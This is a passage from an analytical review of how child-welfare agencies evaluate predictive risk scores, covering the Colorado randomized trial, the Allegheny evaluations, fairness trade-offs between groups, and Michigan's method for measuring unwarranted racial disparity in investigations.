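There is a reasonable case for using both the score and workers' judgment. Grimon and Mills point out that people may have information an algorithm lacks and may care about aims other than accuracy, such as equity. A conference abstract published by the American Economic Association suggests, based on discussion notes, that scores may free workers to concentrate on other signs of maltreatment. The wrong-score episode supports this view, since investigations often confirmed that the families whose scores were too low needed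 help.

However, formulas have a long record of predicting better than unaided judgment. In the county Haim and Vaithianathan studied, screening decisions failed to predict which children would be removed from home within two years, and the score did better. This is worrying because removal rarely happens without an investigation, so the screeners' decisions should have looked more predictive than they were. But the model was built to predict removal, so the comparison favors the model.

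An override can also reflect prejudice against a family. Fogliato and colleagues found a smaller racial gap in screeners' decisions than the score alone would have produced, but that average could hide individual workers who treat families unfairly.

An agency needs to record more than the final decision to tell whether an override reflects a worker's knowledge or a mistake. Screeners should enter a provisional decision and their reasons before the score appears, then give a reason for any override. The agency can then compare outcomes by reason. If overrides explained by "the family already has a caseworker" usually turn out well and those explained by "the score only reflects old history" do not, supervisors will know which overrides to question. Reasons that workers write only after seeing the score are less useful because they may be rationalizations like those in Douglas County.

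The agency also needs an outcome it can observe whether or not it investigates, such as hospital visits for injuries. Suppose screeners closed referrals on 600 children with very high scores. At the rates in the Allegheny hospital study, the agency would expect about 12 of them to have a hospital visit for an abuse injury if the scores were right, but only one or two if the screeners were right that the children were low-risk.

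Comparing the 600 with similar high-scoring children whom the agency did investigate is harder, because an investigation may prevent injuries. If the 600 do just as well without one, that is good evidence that the screeners had relevant information that the score didn't reflect. If they do worse, the screeners may have misjudged the danger, or the investigations may have helped the other children.

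To help separate these explanations, the agency could pick some of the closed high-score referrals at random and give them to an experienced reviewer who sees the call notes and records, but not the score or the first decision. If reviewers would usually have closed them too, the overrides are at least consistent, though two workers can share a prejudice. For referrals that reviewers find uncertain, the agency could then choose at random which families to investigate and compare later injuries between children in the investigated families and those in the others.

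The agency should do the same for cases where screeners override a low score and investigate the family. It may find that its workers are good at spotting danger the model misses but poor at judging which high scores to ignore. It could then let them investigate any low-scoring family they choose, but require a second opinion before they close a high-scoring referral.

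## Measuring the effect on children

The most direct way to test whether a risk score protects children is to show workers the score for a randomly chosen group of families, hide it for the rest, and compare the children's later injuries. An agency can't learn this from its screening rates and overrides. Grimon and Mills ran such a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties, and the February 2026 version of their paper is the fullest evidence so far.

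### The Colorado trial

The county is richer than the national average, and 92 percent of its people are white. It investigates about 30 percent of referrals. On weekday mornings, teams of about five workers review the new referrals and must all agree on each one. Like Allegheny's tool, the county's model predicts removal within two years and gives each child a score from 1 to 20. Its AUC is 0.76. Its developers trained it on about 500,000 records of Colorado children's referrals from 2010 to 2014, and most of its predictive power comes from the household's earlier dealings with child protection. It does not use the new allegation. Workers with enough time could already look up nearly everything it uses.

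The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. The first time a household appeared, the software randomly assigned it to have its scores shown or hidden, and the household kept that assignment if someone reported it again. The analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals, with 2,583 children in the tool group and 2,098 in the control group. Teams heard the hotline call read out, checked the tool, and then discussed the family. Their notes mention a score for at least 73 percent of the children in the tool group. Grimon and Mills compared all the children in the two groups, whether or not the team had looked at the score, because a county that provides a tool can't be sure staff will use it.

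To measure harm, they linked the children to hospital and emergency room records from the whole state. They counted six kinds of visit that earlier research had associated with maltreatment, starting 30 days after the referral so that treatment arranged by an investigator would not count as harm. They then combined the six counts into a harm index. For each kind of visit, they calculated:

(child's number of visits − control group's average) / control group's standard deviation

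The index is the average of these six numbers, rescaled so that the control group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A visit of a rare kind, such as one for confirmed maltreatment, therefore raises the index more than a visit of a common kind.

### Fewer hospital visits

The harm index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the tool group (p = 0.046, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.10 lower to almost no difference. For comparison, children whom the agency removed during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than the other children. The table shows the six kinds of visit separately, and a single visit can count in more than one row.

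| Kind of visit | Visits per 1,000 children without the tool | Estimated change with the tool | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 543 | −69 (−13%) | 0.112 |
| Injury | 166 | −34 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency room visit | 137 | −16 (−12%) | 0.335 |
| Related to drugs or alcohol | 79 | −34 (−44%) | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −5 (−34%) | 0.142 |
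| Diagnosis of maltreatment | 12 | −2 (−16%) | 0.585 |

All six estimates are negative, but none is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. For injuries, the confidence interval runs from a fall of 43 percent to a rise of 2 percent.

The largest difference was among the worst-affected children. About 1.5 percent of the control group (roughly 31 children) were in the top 1 percent of the whole sample on the harm index, compared with about 0.6 percent of the tool group (roughly 16 children; p = 0.004). The index in this top group ranged from 2.6 to 29. If the tool spared nine in every thousand children from an index of about 6, that would account for the entire average effect, so the trial's main result may depend on a few dozen children.

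### Better choices without following the score

The tool did not lead the teams to investigate more families overall, or more of the high-scoring ones. At every score, the chance of an investigation was about the same in both groups.

Grimon and Mills give good reasons for this pattern other than teams ignoring the tool. The law and the current allegation settle many cases. For example, workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history. Many high-scoring children also had open cases, and the agency had investigated 30 percent of children with the top score within the past year.

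Yet the teams with the tool seem to have chosen more of the right families. The main test compares how much harm later came to the children screened out in each group. Random assignment made the two groups equally at risk at the start, and the agency did little or nothing for the children it screened out, so less harm in the tool group would mean that its teams were better at recognizing which families were safe. The harm index for screened-out children was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the tool group, though this difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. Since the number of investigations was about the same, more of the endangered children must have been among those the teams with the tool investigated.

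The difference in harm could partly reflect later decisions, because someone may report a screened-out child again and a team with the tool may then make a better decision. The result was similar but less precise for children whom the agency never investigated during the trial.

Three further tests point the same way:

- **Injuries that investigators found.** Investigators found an injury on about 11 percent of the children they visited in the tool group, compared with 6 percent in the control group. They did not normally see the score, so they probably weren't looking harder.
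- **Earlier hospital visits.** This test covers children who scored 16 to 20. Without the tool, those whom teams chose to investigate had a harm index for the previous 180 days that was 0.24 standard deviations lower than that of the children they screened out. With the tool, the two were about equal. The teams could not see hospital records.
- **Predicted harm.** The researchers predicted each child's later harm index from information that existed before the decision, including hospital records. Without the tool, the children whom teams investigated had slightly lower predicted harm than the others. With the tool, they had slightly higher predicted harm.

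The last two tests suggest the improvement was modest. Teams with the tool stopped passing over the children with the worst hospital histories but did not strongly favor them.

The teams' notes suggest how the tool helped. With the tool, the share of notes mentioning siblings or custody rose from 59 to 63 percent, and the share with words about timing, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", rose from 65 to 69 percent. The reduction in harm was almost entirely among the more complicated referrals. The tool lowered the harm index by about 0.10 where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes, and had no effect elsewhere. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed, but they can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded workers to consider the history.

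In the Douglas County transcripts, scores rarely changed a decision, possibly because teams saw the score only after discussing the referral. Teams in the trial county saw it before the discussion. If the score helps mainly by shaping the discussion, asking workers for a provisional decision before they see it may reduce the benefit.

### Would the model have done better alone?

If the score predicts harm and the teams did not follow it, the county might have done better to base its decisions on the score alone. Grimon and Mills could not test this on real families because the law requires some investigations and rules out others. Instead, they simulated it using the control group and a rule of investigating the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Each child then falls into one of four cells.

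| | Model would investigate | Model would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume the child would have done just as well without the investigation |
| **Team did not investigate** | Take the actual outcome and subtract an assumed benefit | Use the child's actual outcome |

The assumption in the top right cell favors the model, since some of those children would probably have been harmed more without an investigation. The researchers had to guess how much an investigation helps children in the bottom left cell, so they tried a range of values and applied each one to every child in that cell.

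Even with this advantage, the model alone did slightly worse than the teams with the tool unless an investigation reduced harm by more than one standard deviation. An effect that large is unlikely, because it would be about twice the gap between children whom the agency removed and the others. The differences were within the margin of error throughout, so the paper's abstract goes too far when it says that people with the tool "would outperform algorithmic automation". Still, the teams did about as well as the model even in the model's best case, which is a reasonable argument against letting the model decide.

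A second simulation tested whether the county should investigate the highest-scoring families by default, as Allegheny does. Among children who scored 20 and were screened out, the harm index was almost 0.6 when teams lacked the tool and 0.1 when they had it (p = 0.07). A default rule would therefore have caught many endangered children if teams had no score, but far fewer once they had one. Rittenhouse and colleagues, discussed earlier, however, found fewer injuries just above a default threshold, so the benefit of a default may depend on how well screeners already use the score.

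### Results for different groups

Without the tool, the harm index was higher for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls. The tool seems to have narrowed all four gaps.

| Comparison | Gap in harm index without the tool | Estimated reduction in the gap | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other children | 0.38 | 62% | 0.546 |
| Hispanic and other children | 0.18 | 82% | 0.164 |
| Girls and boys | 0.09 | 80% | 0.101 |
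| Children in families with food stamps and others | 0.11 | 55% | 0.172 |

None of these reductions is statistically significant. Grimon and Mills address this with a Bayesian analysis, which updates prior beliefs with the data. They start by treating every effect from a 200 percent reduction in a gap to a 200 percent increase as equally likely. With that assumption, the chance that the gap for Hispanic children narrowed is about 92 percent. Someone who expected only small effects would draw a weaker conclusion about how much it narrowed.

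The tool may also have reduced needless investigations of Black children. In the control group, teams were about 20 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. The gap was largest among children with below-average scores, at 60 points according to the paper's text but 43 according to its table of estimates. According to the table, the tool cut the gap among these children to about 2 points, a statistically significant change.

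But only 170 of the 4,681 children were Black, and dividing them by score and by group left as few as 23 children in some categories. The change was not significant in the preregistered analysis, which uses the full 20-point score instead of splitting it in half, or when the researchers added information on race from hospital records. These results make it less likely that the tool made racial gaps much worse in this county, but they don't establish how it affects Black families.

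In a simulation, choosing families by the model's score alone led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than teams ordered without the tool, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for those children. This is a reason to keep people involved in the decisions.

### Weaknesses and replies

Grimon and Mills registered the six hospital outcomes before the trial but not how they would combine them. Researchers who choose an index after seeing the data can, even unintentionally, choose one that makes the result look better. If the six outcomes are treated as separate tests, at least one should have a p-value of about 0.008 or less, and none comes close. In response, they combine the outcomes in four other ways, all of which show a fall in harm, with p-values between 0.045 and 0.10. The choice of index therefore affects whether the result is significant at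 the 5 percent level, but not its direction.

They also did not register the comparison of the top 1 percent, which produced the trial's most striking result. That result's p-value is low, but it isn't adjusted for the fact that a researcher could have compared the top 2 or 5 percent instead.

The evidence suggests that the tool did not lead parents to avoid doctors, which could have reduced hospital visits without making children safer. The share of children with any hospital visit was about 41 percent in both groups, and less urgent visits did not fall. Cancer was too rare to be a useful check. Another check found no reduction in harm among the 11 percent of the tool group whose scores failed to appear, but the margin of error was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the full trial.

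The random assignment also went wrong in places. The implementing partner's software overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers dropped. A later correction moved 80 children from the control group to the tool group. It also made large families without a recorded mother more likely to get the tool, which the analysis adjusts for. Counting the 80 children as having had no relevant hospital visits shrinks the estimated effect to 0.041 standard deviations (p = 0.101). This assumption is deliberately harsh, but it shows that the result is close to the threshold for statistical significance.

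Some of Grimon and Mills's estimates changed between drafts. An earlier version put the fall in injuries at 29 percent instead of 21. Another found that teams with the tool became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills traced that result to 544 children whose referrals had gone to overflow meetings, where nobody consulted the tool, and have since excluded those children. Earlier versions also reported a highly significant overall reduction in the gaps between groups, which came from a problem with a command in their statistical software. They explain both corrections and still find a fall in harm after making them.

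Rhema Vaithianathan's center in New Zealand, which built the tool, also supplied the trial's researchers with the scores and random assignments. The study belongs to a research program that she leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein, but neither is an author. Princeton University funded the study, and the state's hospital association provided the outcome data. Because the developers did not produce the hospital records, their involvement is less of a concern here than in a study that judges a tool by the agency's own data.

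A more general problem is that the trial was small. Based on its margin of error, injuries had to fall by about a third for it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. In trials too small to detect modest effects reliably, statistically significant estimates tend to be too high. The tool probably reduced harm in this county, but by less than the headline figures.

### If the outcome had been re-referral

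An evaluator with access only to the agency's records would have reported no detectable benefit from the same trial. About 61 percent of the control group had another referral, and the tool lowered this by an estimated 1.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 5.7 points to a rise of 2.1.

Grimon and Mills argue that re-referrals are a noisy measure because they depend on who is watching the family. Referrals from the police, which agencies confirm relatively often, fell by 12.5 percent (p = 0.20), while those from school staff rose by 7.6 percent (p = 0.47). Either change could easily be due to chance, so the difference between them is weak evidence. The general argument is sounder, and Allegheny stopped predicting re-referral for similar reasons.

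The results on removals were even less informative. About 3.5 percent of the control group entered foster care, and the results are compatible with anything from a third fewer removals to 50 percent more. The trial therefore can't show whether the tool separates more families, which many parents would consider the most important question.

In the Northampton County trial, Baron and colleagues randomized supervisors' access to the risk score across 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Access led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest risk, and to fewer later referrals overall. Children may have been safer, but some of the drop could follow directly from the extra placements, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that people were reporting. Hospital records would help distinguish these explanations, though foster care may also change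 how often a child sees a doctor.

### The cost estimate

The Colorado tool cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that. To estimate the savings, Grimon and Mills assume that it prevented the maltreatment of about 20 children. They take $62,500 as a low estimate of what each maltreated child costs the government in special education, criminal justice and health care. The estimated savings are $1.25 million, and even a quarter of that would exceed the tool's two-year cost.

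The figure of 20 children is the weak point, because it comes from the unregistered comparison of the top 1 percent. A child with many hospital visits has not necessarily suffered maltreatment, and the authors acknowledge that many of the children may already have been victims before the trial. Diagnoses of maltreatment fell by only about two per 1,000 children, or five in the whole tool group. Preventing five cases at $62,500 each would save about $300,000, roughly the cost of the tool, but the true number prevented could be zero.

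However, the estimate includes only government spending, not the value of sparing a child from abuse. The tool also costs little compared with investigations, so it is probably worth the money if it prevents even a little serious harm without leading to more of them. The uncertainty about its effect on children matters much more than its price.

### Randomizing by household or by day

The Douglas County transcripts come from an earlier trial by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, who first circulated their results in 2022 and published them in 2025. The trial tested a similar tool but randomized access by team and day instead of by household. Grimon and Mills report that it found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but was too imprecise to detect effects on children, partly because the pandemic disrupted it. Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three trial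 researchers, add that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals but no less likely to close low-risk ones.

Randomizing by day works well for measuring a team's immediate decision. Each meeting with the score provides a comparison for the meetings without it, and a team doesn't have to switch back and forth between the two within one morning. The method is much worse for measuring what happens to children over the following year, because families come back. If half of all meetings have the score, the chance that a family has never had it after *k* referrals is:

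(1/2)*ᵏ*

If each day is randomly assigned to use the tool or not, with equal odds, a child referred on two different days has a one in four chance of being in the control group both times. With three referrals, the chance falls to one in eight. Children in the other Colorado trial averaged 2.2 referrals in 17 months. Under daily randomization, the tool would soon have been used on later referrals of many children who started in the control group, which would have shrunk any difference in injuries between the groups.

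Household randomization prevents this by giving a family the same treatment every time. It has a cost, because siblings tend to have similar outcomes and so provide less information than unrelated children. With *m* children in each household and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the effective sample size is approximately:

number of children / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Grimon and Mills assumed an average of two children per household and a within-household correlation of 0.4 in the trial's power calculation. At those values, their 4,681 children provide about as much information as 3,300 unrelated ones.

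The same workers also dealt with both groups. The trial would understate the tool's effect if workers learned from the scores to judge all families better, because the control group would have benefited too. It would overstate the effect if they used up the day's investigations on families in the tool group and control families did worse as a result. The researchers checked whether control families did worse on days when more of the other families had scores. They found no sign of this, but the margin of error was wide. Randomizing whole offices could avoid both problems, though most counties have too few offices for such a trial.

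### Before and after in Allegheny

Allegheny gave the tool to all its screeners at once, so evaluators had to compare the periods before and after the launch. The county commissioned the first official evaluation from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince at Stanford University. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. It covered only General Protective Services referrals, the class in which screeners have a choice.

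Their main method was an interrupted time series, which projects the old trend forward and measures how far the new results depart from it:

outcome in month *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × (1 after the launch, 0 before) + *d* × (months since the launch)

Here *b* is the old trend, *c* is the immediate jump and *d* is any change in the trend afterwards. This method is better than comparing two averages because it avoids attributing to the tool a change that was already under way.

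A decision to investigate counted as accurate if the agency took further action or someone reported the child again within 60 days. By this measure, accuracy rose after the launch, but part of the gain faded, and it faded faster for Black children. Decisions to screen out may have become slightly less accurate, meaning that more of those children had another referral within 60 days. The share of children the county investigated had been falling, but it stopped falling after the launch. Eleven screeners who handled many referrals both before and after the launch did not become more consistent with one another.

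These measures concern the agency's workload more than children's safety. If an investigator reassures a worried family, closes the case and nobody calls again, the decision to investigate counts as a mistake. The tool also displayed some wrong scores for most of the period after launch, so the evaluation covers a partly faulty version. The county changed other rules at the same time. For example, it had required a home visit before closing certain referrals on children under seven, but lowered that age to four. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince suggest this change may explain the worse results for screened-out children aged four to six.

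Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*, published in 2023, summarizes a second study by the same researchers. The study compares about 31,000 children from before the launch with about 20,000 referred between October 2019 and March 2021, and follows them for six months. It adds a comparison group of Child Protective Services referrals that the county must investigate regardless of the score.

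The comparison group makes a large difference to one result. After the launch, the share of investigated children whose families had a case opened for services fell by 8 percentage points, or 20 percent. The share also fell by 18.4 percent among Child Protective Services referrals, the comparison group. If the other referrals had followed the same trend, their share would have fallen by more than 7 points without the tool. The county therefore attributes the decline to other changes.

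Two further results look better for the tool. Re-referrals fell among General Protective Services cases, except those at the highest risk, but rose among Child Protective Services cases. Removals after an investigation fell significantly among General Protective Services cases, while the fall among Child Protective Services cases was smaller and not significant (p = 0.801). Allegheny County takes this as a sign that the tool and the policies around it may have reduced removals. This evidence is weak because a significant fall in one group and an insignificant fall in the other don't show that the two falls differ, especially when the Child Protective Services group is much smaller.

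The pandemic is a bigger problem. It covered about a year of the 17 months after the launch, and school closures left fewer teachers able to notice and report problems. If teachers are more likely to report neglect and truancy than serious abuse, re-referrals would have fallen more in the General Protective Services group even without the tool. The researchers adjusted for the child's age, race and risk score, among other things, but these adjustments can't fully separate the tool's effect from the pandemic's if the pandemic affected the two groups differently.

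The second evaluation also found smaller differences between Black and white children. The gap in investigations fell by 32 percent, the gap in case openings fell by 92 percent, and the gap in removals disappeared, though only the change in case openings was statistically significant. Allegheny County saw "striking alignment" between these results and two other studies, one by Rittenhouse and colleagues in the same county and an early version of the Colorado trial. The county listed Colorado's reduction in hospital disparities as significant, but the current version of that paper no longer supports this.

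Unlike a trial that splits families within an office, a before-and-after study measures the effect of the whole change, including new rules, training and whatever workers learn along the way. This may be useful to a county that wants to know whether its reform worked as a package. But the study can't show how much of the effect came from the score, and evaluators can easily mistake the effect of an outside event for an effect of the reform. An agency that launches a tool without planning the evaluation may never be able to recover the comparison it needs, like the western county that had no reliable baseline for its morning and afternoon meetings.

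A county that wants to measure harm to children should randomize by household before it gives everyone the score, use hospital records, and register a single main outcome in advance. It probably won't have enough children on its own. Judging by the margin of error in the Colorado trial, a trial would need about 48,000 children, ten times as many as Colorado's had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent fall in injuries. Several counties could reach that number by running the same trial together.

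## Measuring differences between groups of families

A model that reduces injuries on average may still leave one group of families worse off. The Colorado trial estimated that its tool narrowed gaps in harm between groups, but none of the estimates was statistically significant. Most of the evidence therefore comes from agencies' records of whom they investigated and whose children they removed.

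By age 18, 53 percent of Black children in the United States have been through a maltreatment investigation, compared with 28 percent of white children, according to research that Baron and colleagues cite in their study of Michigan. Ten percent of Black children and 5 percent of white children spend time in foster care. These figures don't show how much of the difference agencies cause. Children in one group may be in danger more often, people may report families in that group more readily, or agencies may treat similar families differently.

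### Four kinds of equality

| Measure | What should match between groups |
|---|---|
| Equal investigation rates | The share of referrals that the agency investigates |
| Equal error rates | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Equal calibration | How often the event follows among families with the same predicted probability |
| No unwarranted disparity | The chance of an investigation among children with the same potential for future maltreatment |

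Equal investigation rates are the easiest to check because they require no data on outcomes, but requiring them would make the agency ignore any real difference in danger between groups. Parents whose children are safe have the most reason to want equal specificity, which gives them the same chance of avoiding a needless investigation whatever their group. Screeners who read scores need calibration, so that a 10 percent chance means the same thing for every family.

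An agency usually can't have all of these at once. Suppose a county receives 10,000 referrals each from its north and south, and its flag has a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 80 percent in both areas. The base rate of removal is 10 percent in the north and 4 percent in the south.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals followed by a removal | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correct flags | 600 | 240 |
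| False alarms | 1,800 | 1,920 |
| Share of referrals flagged | 24% | 22% |
| Precision | 25% | 11% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag on a northern family is correct more than twice as often as a flag on a southern one. If the county investigates every flagged family, it investigates southern families on much weaker evidence.

Suppose the county finds a model that keeps sensitivity at 60 percent and is right about 25 percent of flagged families in both places. Rearranging the precision formula gives the false positive rate, where *p* is the base rate:

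false positive rate = sensitivity × [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision]

This works out at 20 percent in the north and 7.5 percent in the south. Northern parents whose children would not be removed are now nearly three times as likely as southern ones to face a needless investigation. When base rates differ between two groups, sensitivity, specificity and precision can't all be the same for both groups unless the flags are never wrong.

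Calibrated probabilities lead to the same conflict. Suppose a model gives every family either a 2 percent or an 18 percent chance of removal, and these probabilities are accurate in both the north and the south. Half of northern families and an eighth of southern families get 18 percent, which produces the base rates of 10 and 4 percent. If the county investigates every family with an 18 percent chance, it investigates 90 percent of the northern families who would have a removal and 56 percent of the southern ones. It also investigates 46 percent of the northern families who would not have a removal, compared with 11 percent of the southern ones.

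If the benefits and harms of an investigation are the same in both places, the threshold rule supports this model, because the model applies the same cut-off probability to everyone. But this puts northern families who don't need an investigation at a disadvantage. Whether that is fair is a moral question, and the county should choose a measure before seeing which one makes its model look best.

Sensitivity estimates are imprecise for small groups. In a group with 40 removals, a measured sensitivity of 60 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 45 to 75 percent. A county that finds no significant difference between groups may have too few cases to detect one.

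### When base rates reflect biased reporting

The north's higher base rate may reflect more reporting rather than more danger to children. Suppose the county predicts re-referral instead of removal, and children are equally safe in both places, but northern neighbors and teachers call the hotline two and a half times as readily. The recorded base rates could then be 10 and 4 percent. Equalizing the error rates wouldn't remove this label bias, because the evaluator would count flags on over-reported families as correct.

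There is evidence both that reporting is biased and that the danger to children differs between racial groups. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite studies in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse if the child was Black and to overlook abuse if the child was white. They also cite national research in which racial differences in substantiated abuse resembled those in infant mortality, low birth weight and premature birth. In several other studies, racial gaps in child protection shrank, and some reversed, once researchers accounted for income.

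If agencies scrutinize poor families more closely, and Black families are more likely to be poor, adjusting for income hides part of the unequal treatment. *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to compare children by their risk of future maltreatment instead of by their families' characteristics.

### The Allegheny tool without its screeners

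*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares Allegheny screeners' decisions on General Protective Services referrals with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child whom the county's tool rated high risk. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the analysis with corrected data that the county sent later. The table gives the corrected figures.

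| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that screeners reduced the tool's racial disparity by 10.8 points. That is true compared with the tool alone, but the gap in screeners' decisions was almost the same before the tool existed, so they may have largely carried on as before, without deliberately correcting the tool.

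The tool-only gap also depends on the cut-off. The high-risk category covered 58 percent of children, while screeners investigated about 47 percent of the Black and white children. If the county had investigated only the children marked for a "mandatory" investigation by the tool, the gap would have been 11.7 points (32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children). A fairer comparison would use a cut-off that selected as many children as the screeners did. The gap would probably still have been well above 7 points, since it was larger than that at both of the cut-offs above. This early version of the tool also predicted re-referral, a target that the county later dropped partly because it overrepresented Black children.

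The main objection to the comparison is that the county never meant the tool to be used alone. The county's human services department notes in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that supervisors regularly override the defaults. In its coverage of the research, the Associated Press said that workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore call the comparison "purely theoretical". They are right that it doesn't show how the tool affected real families, but it is still a useful warning to any agency that plans to make its defaults harder to override, or whose staff have stopped questioning the score.

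The corrected data also reversed the comparison between the tool alone and screeners. In the original analysis, the tool was correct for 51.0 percent of children and screeners for 46.5 percent. In the corrected analysis, the tool was correct for 48.4 percent and screeners for 50.4 percent. The county's new rules for excluding cases and identifying children had cut the sample from 51,750 to 35,697. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. The racial gap in accuracy hardly changed, at 13.6 percentage points for the tool and 5.8 for screeners. All of these figures measure screeners' accuracy against events that the tool was built to predict but that screeners were not trying to predict.

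### Racial gaps before and after the tool

For an agency deciding whether to use a model, the relevant comparison is with the decisions its staff made before. Rittenhouse and colleagues made this comparison with 79,725 General Protective Services referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. They classed a referral as Black if it involved at least one Black child, and as white if it involved at least one white child and no Black children. They then estimated:

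change in gap = (Black rate after − white rate after) − (Black rate before − white rate before)

Before the launch in August 2016, screeners investigated Black referrals 10.9 percentage points more often than white ones. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among referrals with similar allegations, risk scores and other details, the gap was 6.4 points before the launch and fell by 3.1 points afterwards.

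The gap changed most among referrals that scored 18 to 20, falling from 9.2 points to 3.2. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute this to the high-risk protocol, because its default applies to most of these families whatever the screener thinks of them. The gap among these referrals stayed smaller, but the gap across all referrals dropped sharply in the year of the launch and then widened again.

The method assumes that the gap would not have changed without the tool. A 2014 amendment in Pennsylvania had broadened the definition of abuse and the list of people who must report it, which could have affected Black and white families differently. The analysis adjusts for the type of allegation and the type of reporter. Any other explanation would also have to account for the larger effect at high scores.

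However, the result seems to depend on the period and the unit of analysis. The gap fell by only 0.7 points in Stapleton and colleagues' corrected figures. Their data begin in 2015 instead of 2010 and count children instead of referrals.

The gap in removals within three months of a referral also fell, by 1.9 points from 3.7. A stricter version of the analysis subtracts any change in the gap among Child Protective Services referrals, where screeners don't use the score. This reduces the estimated fall to 1.7 points, about half of the earlier gap, and the result is significant only at the 10 percent level. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.5 points to almost no change.

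To check whether decisions had also improved, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted two kinds of error. A false negative was a referral that screeners closed but where a removal followed within six months. A false positive was an investigated referral with no removal in that time or, in a second version, no substantiated allegation.

| Share of referrals | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
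|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 3.0% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| False positives (no removal) | 42.8% | 41.2% | 37.0% | 35.6% |
| False positives (nothing substantiated) | 24.8% | 20.2% | 21.7% | 17.8% |

Every figure fell by a statistically significant amount. But these "rates" appear to be shares of all referrals, not the usual error rates. The false positive rate is usually the share of referrals investigated among those that were not followed by a removal. For Child Protective Services referrals it would be 100 percent, because the county investigates all of them, but the paper gives 89 to 96 percent.

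The choice of denominator matters most for false negatives. Suppose 100 of 1,000 referrals lead to a removal, and screeners had closed 30 of those 100. Later, 80 of 1,000 referrals lead to a removal, and screeners had closed 27 of those 80. False negatives fall from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of all referrals, but the share of removals that screeners missed rises from 30 to 34 percent.

Fewer removals would reduce the number of false negatives even if screeners became no better at recognizing danger, and this may have happened with Black families. Summing the coefficients in the version without controls gives a fall of about 1.4 points in removals within three months among Black referrals after the launch, and a rise of about 0.5 points among white ones. The improvement for white families is more convincing, because screeners missed fewer removals even though removals had not become rarer.

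The false positives are also hard to interpret. An investigation that leads to drug treatment and keeps a family together counts as a false positive because the child was not removed. The improvement is much larger under the second definition, but that definition relies on substantiation, which the tool's developers had found meant little for these referrals.

Among the highest-scoring families, false negatives fell for both groups, while investigations without a removal increased. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that this was probably a good trade, since leaving a child in severe danger is much worse than investigating a high-risk family without removing anyone. Their argument is reasonable, but the paper doesn't measure harm using data from outside the agency, such as injury records. The two authors who helped build the tool still work with the county and have interests in a data consulting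 company. An independent team with hospital records could provide a stronger test.

### Comparing children with the same potential for maltreatment

A gap in investigation rates is unwarranted if it remains between children who would face the same future at home. Baron and colleagues developed a way to measure this in Michigan. Let μ be the share of all children who would be maltreated again if they stayed at home. Then:

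unwarranted disparity = μ × *D*₁ + (1 − μ) × *D*₀

Here *D*₁ is the difference between the investigation rates of Black and white children who would be maltreated again, and *D*₀ is the same difference among children who would be safe. *D*₁ is a gap in sensitivity and *D*₀ is a gap in false positive rates, but both are based on what would happen at home instead of what the agency later did. An evaluator should report the two separately, because positive and negative gaps can cancel out in the average.

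The difficulty is that nobody knows what would have happened at home to a child who went into foster care. Baron and colleagues start from this identity:

share of endangered children investigated = 1 − (share of all children screened out and later maltreated) / (share of all children who would be maltreated at home)

If 10 percent of a group's children would have been maltreated at home, and 4 percent were screened out and later maltreated, the agency investigated the other 6 percent, or 60 percent of the endangered children. Evaluators can get the 4 percent from the records but have to estimate the 10 percent.

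Michigan's hotline sends each call to the available screener who has waited longest, so all screeners on a shift receive similar calls. Some screeners' calls almost never lead to foster care, so the records show what happens at home to nearly all the children in those calls. Baron and colleagues extrapolate the pattern across screeners to a placement rate of zero, separately for Black and white children. The same approach works for investigators, whom most local offices assign in rotation.

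The method depends little on this extrapolation because only 2 percent of calls lead to foster care. When Baron and colleagues varied the assumed share of placed children in danger at home from none to all, the estimate for screening stayed between about 4.95 and 5.1 percentage points.

The main results, based on 206,570 calls and 244,576 investigations, are as follows:

- Screeners sent Black children for investigation 5 points more often than white children with the same potential for maltreatment.
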